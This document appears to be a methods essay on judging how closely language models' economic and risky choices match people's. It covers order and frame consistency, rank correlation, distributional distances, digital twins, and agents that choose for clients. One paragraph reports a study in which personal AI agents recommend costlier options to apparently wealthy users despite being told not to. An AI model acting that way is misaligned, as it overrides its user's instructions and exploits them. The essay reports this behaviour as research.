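order consistency = 1 − average of |p(A listed first) − p(A listed second)|

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gains) − (1 − p(losses))|

Order and frame had almost no effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational models. People were much closer in stability to the reasoning models, but made different choices from them. The conversational models chose slightly more like people but were much less stable than people, so their instability was not a human trait they had picked up.

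This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scores can reward or punish the wrong things.

| Agent | Order consistency | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the less risky option | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the first option listed | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses by coin toss gets a perfect score because its choice share is always 50%. The human group's choice shares were closer to 50% than the models', which alone would raise the group's scores. An agent that always avoids risk scores zero for frame consistency, although consistent risk aversion is compatible with expected utility theory.

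The frame score is also high for the best-known human pattern, in which people avoid a gamble over gains but take it over losses. In Kahneman and Tversky's problems with 3,000 and 4,000 Israeli pounds, 20% of people took the gamble when it was a gain and 92% when it was a loss. The formula compares the 20% who took the first gamble with the 8% who refused the second, so the difference is |0.20 − 0.08| = 0.12 and the score is 0.88. People's high frame consistency therefore doesn't mean that they treated gains and losses alike. A better test would describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses, so that any change in the choice would be a real inconsistency.

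A group's choices can also be consistent across orders when its members' choices are not. If half of the people always took the first option and the other half always took the second, each option would get 50% of the group's choices in both orders. The group's order consistency would be perfect even though every member chose entirely by position.

The models' sensitivity to order may be partly due to the choice of gambles. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical investments. Nine scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating the two labels equally. This did no harm because the options were the same. The models' rankings of clearly different investments were fairly stable. Position seems to matter mainly when a model is nearly indifferent, and two of the three pairs used by Ge and colleagues are near-ties.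 Order might affect the conversational models less on easier choices.

### Choosing a measure for simulating people

Someone who wants to simulate human subjects with a language model needs to compare its answers with human answers. A model that is consistent where people contradict themselves would be a worse simulator.

But similarity measures can also rank the wrong model higher. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona use a "Turing test" that measures how often a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random human answer. Suppose people choose three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model that always gives the most popular answer wins 40% of these comparisons, while one that reproduces the human shares exactly wins only 27%. Because the test can give the more human-like model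 a lower score, they also measure the distance between the distributions of model and human answers.

Which human errors a model should copy depends on what it is used for. One of the experiments asked applicants for call-centre jobs to choose between positions with different wages and schedules. The researchers who ran it estimated that 25% to 30% of the applicants weren't paying attention and chose at random. A model should reproduce these random choices if it forecasts how many applicants will pick each job, but not if it estimates how much workers value flexible hours or gives advice.

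### Choosing a measure for giving advice

Advice shouldn't depend on which option the user mentions first, so order consistency is a reasonable minimum requirement for a model that gives advice, along with tests of whether it calculates probabilities and payoffs correctly. Correlation with people's choices is much less relevant, because people often ask for advice to avoid common mistakes.

In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that tries to influence users. Some wanted it to be impartial, and others wanted it to leave the decision to them. An AI adviser that strongly and consistently favors risky options would pass a consistency test but could still push users toward those options.

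Human data become useful again if the adviser has to work out what a client wants. The model's inferences should then be compared with people's inferences about somebody else's preferences. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o did very well on this task but was mediocre at predicting choices between gambles.

### Choosing a measure for acting on someone's behalf

An agent that acts for one person should choose as that person would want, even if most people would choose differently. The natural measure of this is how closely its choices agree with that person's own.

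Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran such a test with 267 Americans. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent. The subjects later made 13 similar choices, and the researchers checked how many Claude Opus 4.5 could predict. Subjects had a reason to write useful instructions because the agents' predictions could determine their bonuses.

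| What the predictor knew | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| The 13 earlier choices, using a standard expected-utility model instead of Claude | 75% |

An agent that ignored its client would still have been right about two-thirds of the time (first row), and learning about the person added at most ten percentage points to that baseline. A person's earlier choices were slightly more informative than their instructions, and two well-chosen ones matched the instructions. Accuracy was 73% when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's earlier choices, so the problem with people's own instructions was mainly that people are bad at describing their preferences.

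The last row suggests that an agent doesn't have to give up much consistency to match its client. The expected-utility model assumes that each person has one stable attitude to risk, apart from random error, and it did as well as Claude, which had no such restriction. But the people who most often violated expected utility theory were also the hardest to predict.

If the client gives no guidance, a model chooses investments according to its own attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences by the score μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is an investment's expected return, σ is its standard deviation (both in percent) and β is the model's aversion to risk. For example, suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. For the least cautious model they tested, with a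 β of 0.0031, the scores are 5.6 and 6.9, so it tends to choose the riskier investment. For the most cautious, with a β of 0.0114, they are 4.4 and −1.4, so it tends to choose the safer one. Those two models can both choose consistently, but at most one of them suits a given client.

Making the same choice regardless of product order matters more for an agent than for a simulated subject, because sellers control the order. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found strong order effects in shopping agents and cites earlier work in which nudges influenced models more than they influenced people. Position is most likely to decide the choice when products are nearly equally good, as competing products often are.

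*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that whether to delegate to a system depends on the context and on the system's combination of alignment and accuracy, both of which are uncertain. A single score therefore isn't enough to decide whether to delegate.

### Behaviour and expectations

Liu and colleagues propose training separate models because aligning a model with how people behave is a different goal from aligning it with how people expect others to behave. The two goals differ because people expect others to be more rational than they actually are.

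If people expect others to behave rationally, they may judge a model that follows expected value to be human-like, even though real people choose differently. Asking human judges whether a model seems human would then test it against their expectations, so testing it against human behaviour requires data on people's actual choices.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that learning to imitate human-written answers might move a model towards human behaviour, while learning from human ratings might move it towards what the raters expect. In comparisons, post-trained models often predict people less well than their base models do, which fits the second half of the hypothesis. But in the Olmo 3 models that Ge and colleagues examined, the stage that trains on ratings or comparisons made no systematic difference. The split between reasoning and conversational models seemed to arise earlier, when the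 models learned from example answers, so the content of those examples may matter more than the type of training.

Two goals are probably too few, because how I expect a stranger to choose may differ from how I want an agent to choose for me. I may expect strangers to maximise their average winnings and still want my own agent to play safe. Ellis and Huang found a related conflict within individuals, whose instructions and earlier choices often implied different answers. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang counted an answer as correct if it matched the person's later choice. That rule is sensible for prediction, but someone who writes "don't gamble" and then gambles might have preferred the agent to follow the instruction.

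Tak and colleagues similarly distinguish models used for simulation, where human emotional biases may be desirable, from models used to make consistent decisions, where those biases are a safety concern. They recommend judging the trade-off separately for each use.

### Why neither score should be the goal

If developers used 1 − CCEI as a training penalty, as Andrews proposes, a model that always spent everything on the same good would have a penalty of zero. Consistency looks safe to optimise because it doesn't favour any particular preferences. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, also found that people whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15% to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other factors. But those people may simply be more careful or better with numbers, and a model can get the same score without either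 quality.

A model can also pass one set of consistency tests and be inconsistent in a way they don't cover. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models complied best with their four axioms, but the one they studied most closely, a small Qwen3 model, would sell objects for less than it would pay to buy them. People usually do the opposite. An agent that would pay $10 for a mug and sell it for $8 loses $2 every time someone sells it the mug and buys it back. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them price things too generously.

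Optimising a model for similarity to people has different drawbacks. It rewards the model for learning common mistakes and for applying the majority's taste to everyone. An agent that always took the sure 3,000 Israeli pounds would agree with 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents but make the wrong choice for the other 20%.

Some faults wouldn't lower a model's consistency or its correlation with human choices. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) is about personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to users who seem wealthy, even when the user has asked them not to. Such an agent could be consistent with each user, and its choices could also correlate well with human ones, since richer people tend to buy more expensive things. To detect the problem, a researcher would have to vary only the clues to the user's wealth and compare the prices of the recommendations.

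## What a high correlation leaves out

Rho compares only the order of choices, so a model that always gives a stranger twice as much money as people do can still score 1. Rho can also be high when a model's answers vary much less than people's, when the model reacts differently than people do to a change in the problem, or when its choices in one kind of task poorly predict its choices in another.

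### The wrong amounts

Real models do give the wrong amounts. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten older models with freely downloadable weights play the dictator game about 120 times each. The researchers varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to explain its offer, and whether it played the game or advised a player. Most models offered close to half when they played. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

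As a check, the models also played a version in which the other player chooses which of the two shares to take. Even a selfish player does best by splitting equally in this version, so unlike the dictator game, it doesn't separate fairness from self-interest. The models offered about half, as expected.

To compare the models with people, the researchers fitted a standard formula for inequality aversion. If a player gives away a share p of the pot, up to half, the value of the offer to that player is

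v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

where α measures how much the player dislikes getting more than the other person. Giving away another tenth of the pot costs 0.1 and reduces the inequality by 0.2, which is worth 0.2α. A player with an α above 0.5 therefore prefers an equal split, and one with an α below 0.5 prefers to keep everything. The human estimate that Cook and colleagues cite, from a survey of earlier experiments, is about 0.42. Their estimates for eight of the models are between 1.5 and 3.7, and Maverick's is 0.17. (The economists who devised the formula used α for the dislike of getting less, so the paper may have picked the wrong one of two human figures. The other is 0.49, which is also below 0.5.)

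The models' generosity depended heavily on their role. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46% of the pot as a player, but recommended offering about 1% as an adviser. Any single estimate for such a model therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts. Some of the generosity may also come from confusing the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that responders usually accept such offers. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, but in this version of the dictator game the dictator keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses.

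Mean squared error would detect wrong amounts, as in the earlier example with eight problems, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. The average gap between model and human answers shows that. Estimated parameters such as α are easier to compare across experiments, but they depend on the formula being roughly right. The researchers couldn't estimate them for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied.

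### Too little variation from round to round

People change their choices when they repeat a task, but models often don't. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) compared three models, now outdated, with people who had played a seller in 60 auctions. The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept. If any bid reaches it, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher. Otherwise, the item goes unsold. For each model, the researchers created 40 simulated sellers with the age, gender and field of study of real subjects.

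| | Average profit per round | Average reserve price | Standard deviation of reserve price | Entropy of reserve prices (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.3 | 5.1 |

The profits are nearly the same, but people's reserve prices varied two to three times as much as the models'. Entropy measures how many different prices the sellers used and how evenly they used them. Four equally common prices give 2 bits, and sixteen give 4 bits. GPT-4o had the highest standard deviation of the three models but the lowest entropy, so it probably used a few prices that were far apart.

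Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend towards rational, profit-maximising behaviour is doubtful for the auction. With one bidder, a seller who sets a reserve price of r expects to earn r × (1 − F(r)), where F(r) is the chance that the bidder values the item at less than r. The best reserve prices for the experiment's two distributions of valuations are about 42 and 63, and they are the same with more bidders. The models' average prices were further from these figures than people's. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average price of 2, which would earn about 1.5 per round under the less favourable distribution, compared with 10.5 at the best price. The models still made similar profits overall because, with several bidders, the second-highest bid usually sets the price.

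The description better fits the study's other task, the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. If a paper costs $3 and sells for $12, the best order is 300 × (12 − 3)/12 = 225. The models stayed close to the best order, while people's orders varied widely.

The researchers also gave the models the first 30 rounds of a real person's auctions and asked them to continue in the same way. They measured the match with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two sets of answers. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Imitation reduced the average distance from 0.62 to 0.31. Part of the remaining distance is noise, because two samples of 30 independent prices from the same distribution would have an average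 distance of up to about 0.2. But imitation only roughly doubled the models' entropy, which was still well below people's.

### Too little variation between people

Averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of a group gives away nothing and the other half gives $50, while a model always gives $25. The averages are equal, so neither rho nor the squared error between averages reflects the difference. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5, and the Wasserstein distance, the average shift that would turn one distribution into the other, is $25.

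*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* uses such distances to compare eight language models with ten decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. In one test, 1,000 American households had chosen one of seven answers to describe how an unexpected rise or fall in earnings would change their spending. The four leading decision models came closer to the human distribution than the language models in all 36 comparisons. Most language models did worse than a guess that gave all seven answers the same probability.

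These comparisons used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the human share of an answer and q the model's. It heavily penalises a model that never chooses an answer many people choose. The study's "Turing test", by contrast, favours a model that always gives the most popular answer. On that test, the leading decision models were better in 6 of the 36 comparisons, worse in 7, and not significantly different in 23.

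The two measures give conflicting results even in the earlier example, where people choose three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The calculation below mixes a 1% chance of a random answer into every distribution, as the study did, to keep the KL divergence finite.

| Model's answers | Turing test wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular option | 40% | 1.40 |
| Each option a third of the time | 17% | 0.20 |
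| The same shares as people | 27% | 0 |

The model that always picks the favourite scores better on the Turing test than random guessing, but random guessing has a much lower divergence. A researcher interested in both typical answers and variety should report both measures, along with the scores of simple guessing rules for comparison.

Variation affects forecasts as well. In the same study, the models chose between an office job and a more flexible one at 29 wage gaps. People moved gradually towards the flexible job as its relative pay rose, while the models switched abruptly. If a model's choice rate rises at every step, its rho with the human curve is 1 no matter how steep the rise. But an employer relying on the steep curve would expect a small pay rise to change almost everyone's choice.

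For a single choice between two gambles, the choice share already describes the whole distribution, so these distances add little. The share doesn't show how one person's choices go together. Suppose people take each of ten gambles 50% of the time. Half of them might take all ten and the other half none, or everybody might toss a coin for each gamble. A researcher who matches the shares by sampling a model independently for each gamble gets coin-tossers, and only one simulated person in 512 takes all ten or none. Comparing how much the total number of gambles taken varies between people would detect this, because the standard deviation is 5 in the first case and 1.6 for the coin-tossers.

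### Simulating particular people

Digital twins are meant to restore this variety by giving a model detailed information about real individuals. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test so far, using people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Each twin was a language model with one person's answers in its prompt. The researchers compared the answers of 1,784 of these people and their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

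| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twin's accuracy was 75%, compared with 73% for a model with no information about the person and 63% for random answers. Giving the twin more than 500 of the person's answers improved accuracy by about one percentage point over giving it no information, and by no significant amount over giving it only demographics.

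The benefit is clearer in the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Noise in individual answers can explain only part of the shortfall. The cash values in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had a correlation of 0.55 between sessions. If people's answers were only that repeatable, a perfect twin could still reach a correlation of √0.55 ≈ 0.74.

An earlier study of digital twins built from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did. They point out that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated them across people for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if every twin just gives the average person's answers.

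The twins were also unreliable about averages. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 human standard deviations. The average of a random sample of n people is typically off by 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins were about as accurate as a sample of eight people. This slightly overstates their accuracy, since their errors were larger on some outcomes than on others. Their answers varied less than people's and were too rational.

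Simulated opinion surveys have similar problems. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion report, Smith finds that simulated respondents make some opinions look nearly universal.

A researcher who claims to simulate individuals' economic choices should therefore report the correlation across people for each problem and compare it with the result for a model given only their demographics.

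### Similar choices for different reasons

If a model and people agree for different reasons, their choices may diverge when the problem changes. Sun and colleagues tested this with choices between standard and premium products, using a theory that Shleifer, one of the team, had developed with others. According to the theory, people pay more attention to quality and less to price when the situation leads them to see a purchase as a treat rather than as routine.

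The researchers worded each purchase to suggest either a treat, such as a reward, or an ordinary purchase, such as a replacement. Like people, all 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase sounded like a treat. On average, they chose it more than twice as often.

They then raised the price of the premium product in steps, up to double, and separately varied its quality. This showed how strongly each model responded to price and quality in each situation. Suppose a premium jam is 10 points better than the standard one and costs 12 points more. A shopper who weights quality and price equally scores it 10 − 12 = −2 and buys the standard jam. If the shopper thinks of the jam as a treat and halves the weight on price, the score becomes 10 − 6 = 4. A model could get the same score by keeping both weights and adding 6 points to anything premium. If the price difference then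 doubles to 24, the shopper's score falls to 10 − 12 = −2, which is close to indifference, and the model's falls to 10 − 24 + 6 = −8, a firm preference for the standard jam.

The team could measure these weights in ten models, for five ways of describing the purchase. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as people are supposed to, in only 26% of the 50 combinations. It made only one of these changes in 62% and neither in 12%. If a coin toss decided each direction, the expected figures would be 25%, 50% and 25%, so the models matched the full human pattern about as often as they would by chance.

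The models weren't choosing at random, though. Doubling the price ratio reduced premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio increased them by 44. Some results also fit the theory. For example, the wording had the most effect on products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities. The study's main weakness is that no people answered the same questions, so the human pattern comes from the theory and earlier experiments.

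*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast using the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), which is therefore infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

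Most of the 28 models also made modest bids. The median was $10 at a temperature of 0.7 and $20 at a temperature of zero, and only two or three models bid an infinite amount. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21, and 25 or 26 models bid $21.

The shorter game can't be worth more than the original, because the limit only removes the largest prizes. At a temperature of 0.7, at least half of the models bid $10 or less for the original and all but two bid $21 for the shorter version, so at least 12 models offered more for the worse game. Those bids are inconsistent regardless of how people would bid. The models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and given a reasonable-looking number when it was infinite.

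Other changes gave similar results. When the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times, about half bid $100 per game, the most they could afford. Asking a model to imagine being human increased the number of human-like reactions from 13 to 27 out of 112. Huang and colleagues used earlier research to judge which reactions were human-like and had no people play these versions. They also turned off reasoning mode in most of the models.

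Both studies looked only at choices, and what they call differences in mechanism are differences in how choices change when one feature of the problem changes. These differences therefore matter even to someone who cares only about what a model chooses, not how it arrives at the choice. A researcher could measure the same failures by varying those features systematically, collecting human answers to each problem, and correlating the changes in the model's choices with the changes in people's. Rho doesn't reflect these failures when the original problems don't include such variations, or when a few large differences between problems dominate the ranking.

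### From gambles to advice

A model that is cautious with gambles may still give risky advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured attitudes to risk in three ways. In survey questions, subjects said how likely they were to do things like go skydiving. In lottery questions, they chose between a gamble and a sure payment. The third test used dilemmas described by real people, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The researchers scored how risky the subjects' written advice was, and separately whether the subjects preferred riskier or safer advice written by others.

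The study tested 547 people and 54 language models, and kept the 29 models that were competent and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful.

| | Survey score predicts it? | Lottery score predicts it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that models write | Yes | No |
| Advice that models prefer | Yes | No |
| Advice that people write | No | No |
| Advice that people prefer | Yes | No |

Lottery scores predicted nothing about how either models or people responded to the dilemmas, which suggests that lottery choices measure something narrow. If so, a high correlation with people on gambles is weak evidence that a model handles other risks as people do.

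Part of the problem is that many models chose by expected value when the prizes were $10, so they got the same score. The researchers had to raise the prizes to at least $1,000 to see differences. Even then, some models ranked very differently in the survey and the lotteries. Most of Anthropic's models were among the more willing to take risks in the survey but among the more cautious with lotteries.

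The survey result held up fairly well when the researchers changed the prompts, and five newer models roughly followed the same trend. But the 29 models came from only a few companies, and models from one company tend to resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 29 independent models would.

A researcher who wants to make a claim about risk-taking in general should add a second type of task, preferably one close to the model's intended use. If the model will advise investors, the researcher could compare its written recommendations with those of human advisers, in addition to comparing choices between gambles.

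### When the order is enough

Rank correlation is still a good measure for some purposes. Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which uses simulations to help decide what to test on people, from confirmatory research, which uses the simulated results themselves as evidence. Exploratory research often needs only a ranking. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for encouraging people to save but can test only ten. If a model's predictions have a rho of 0.6 with the true effects, and both roughly follow a bell curve, the ten ideas it ranks highest will on average beat a typical idea by about 62% as much as the ten best ideas would. This holds even if the model exaggerates every effect.

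Rho covers the whole ranking, so a model could have a high rho because it orders the weak ideas well, even if it orders the strong ones badly. The researcher also has to estimate rho from earlier experiments, which may not resemble the new ones.

Ranks are also useful when two sets of scores have no common unit. In Liu and colleagues' candy experiment, people ranked the choices directly while the models compared them in pairs, so there were no levels to compare. Fish and colleagues had different language models judge which advice was riskier. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation because a squared error would have depended on how each judge's scores were scaled. The correlations were at least 0.96.

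Researchers who have some human data can also correct wrong levels fairly easily. For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with many model predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large group will accept an offer. In a sample of 200 people, it predicts 68%, but only 55% accept. The model's prediction for the sample is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large group is 57%.

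How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. With unlimited predictions and the best weighting, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r², where r is the correlation across people on that question. With an r of 0.6, 100 people would be as informative as 156 without the predictions, but with the digital twins' r of 0.197, only as informative as 104. A high rho across problems doesn't guarantee any such gain.

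### What to report with rho

A study that uses rank correlation to compare a model with people should state:

- what it ranked (problems, people or treatment effects), how many there were, and how the researchers chose them;
- how many people answered each problem, and what they stood to gain or lose;
- the model's version, the exact prompts and settings, the number of replies per problem, and how many replies were unusable;
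- which option the choice shares count, and how many of the model's shares are tied;
- a confidence interval for rho, and whether it covers new problems, new people or both;
- the rho of a simple rule, such as expected value, on the same problems, and an estimate of the noise ceiling;
- the average gap and the mean squared error, before and after any rescaling on separate human data;
- how much the answers vary, for the model and for people;
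- how the model's choices and people's change when one feature of the problem changes;
- results from a second type of task, if the study makes claims beyond the first.
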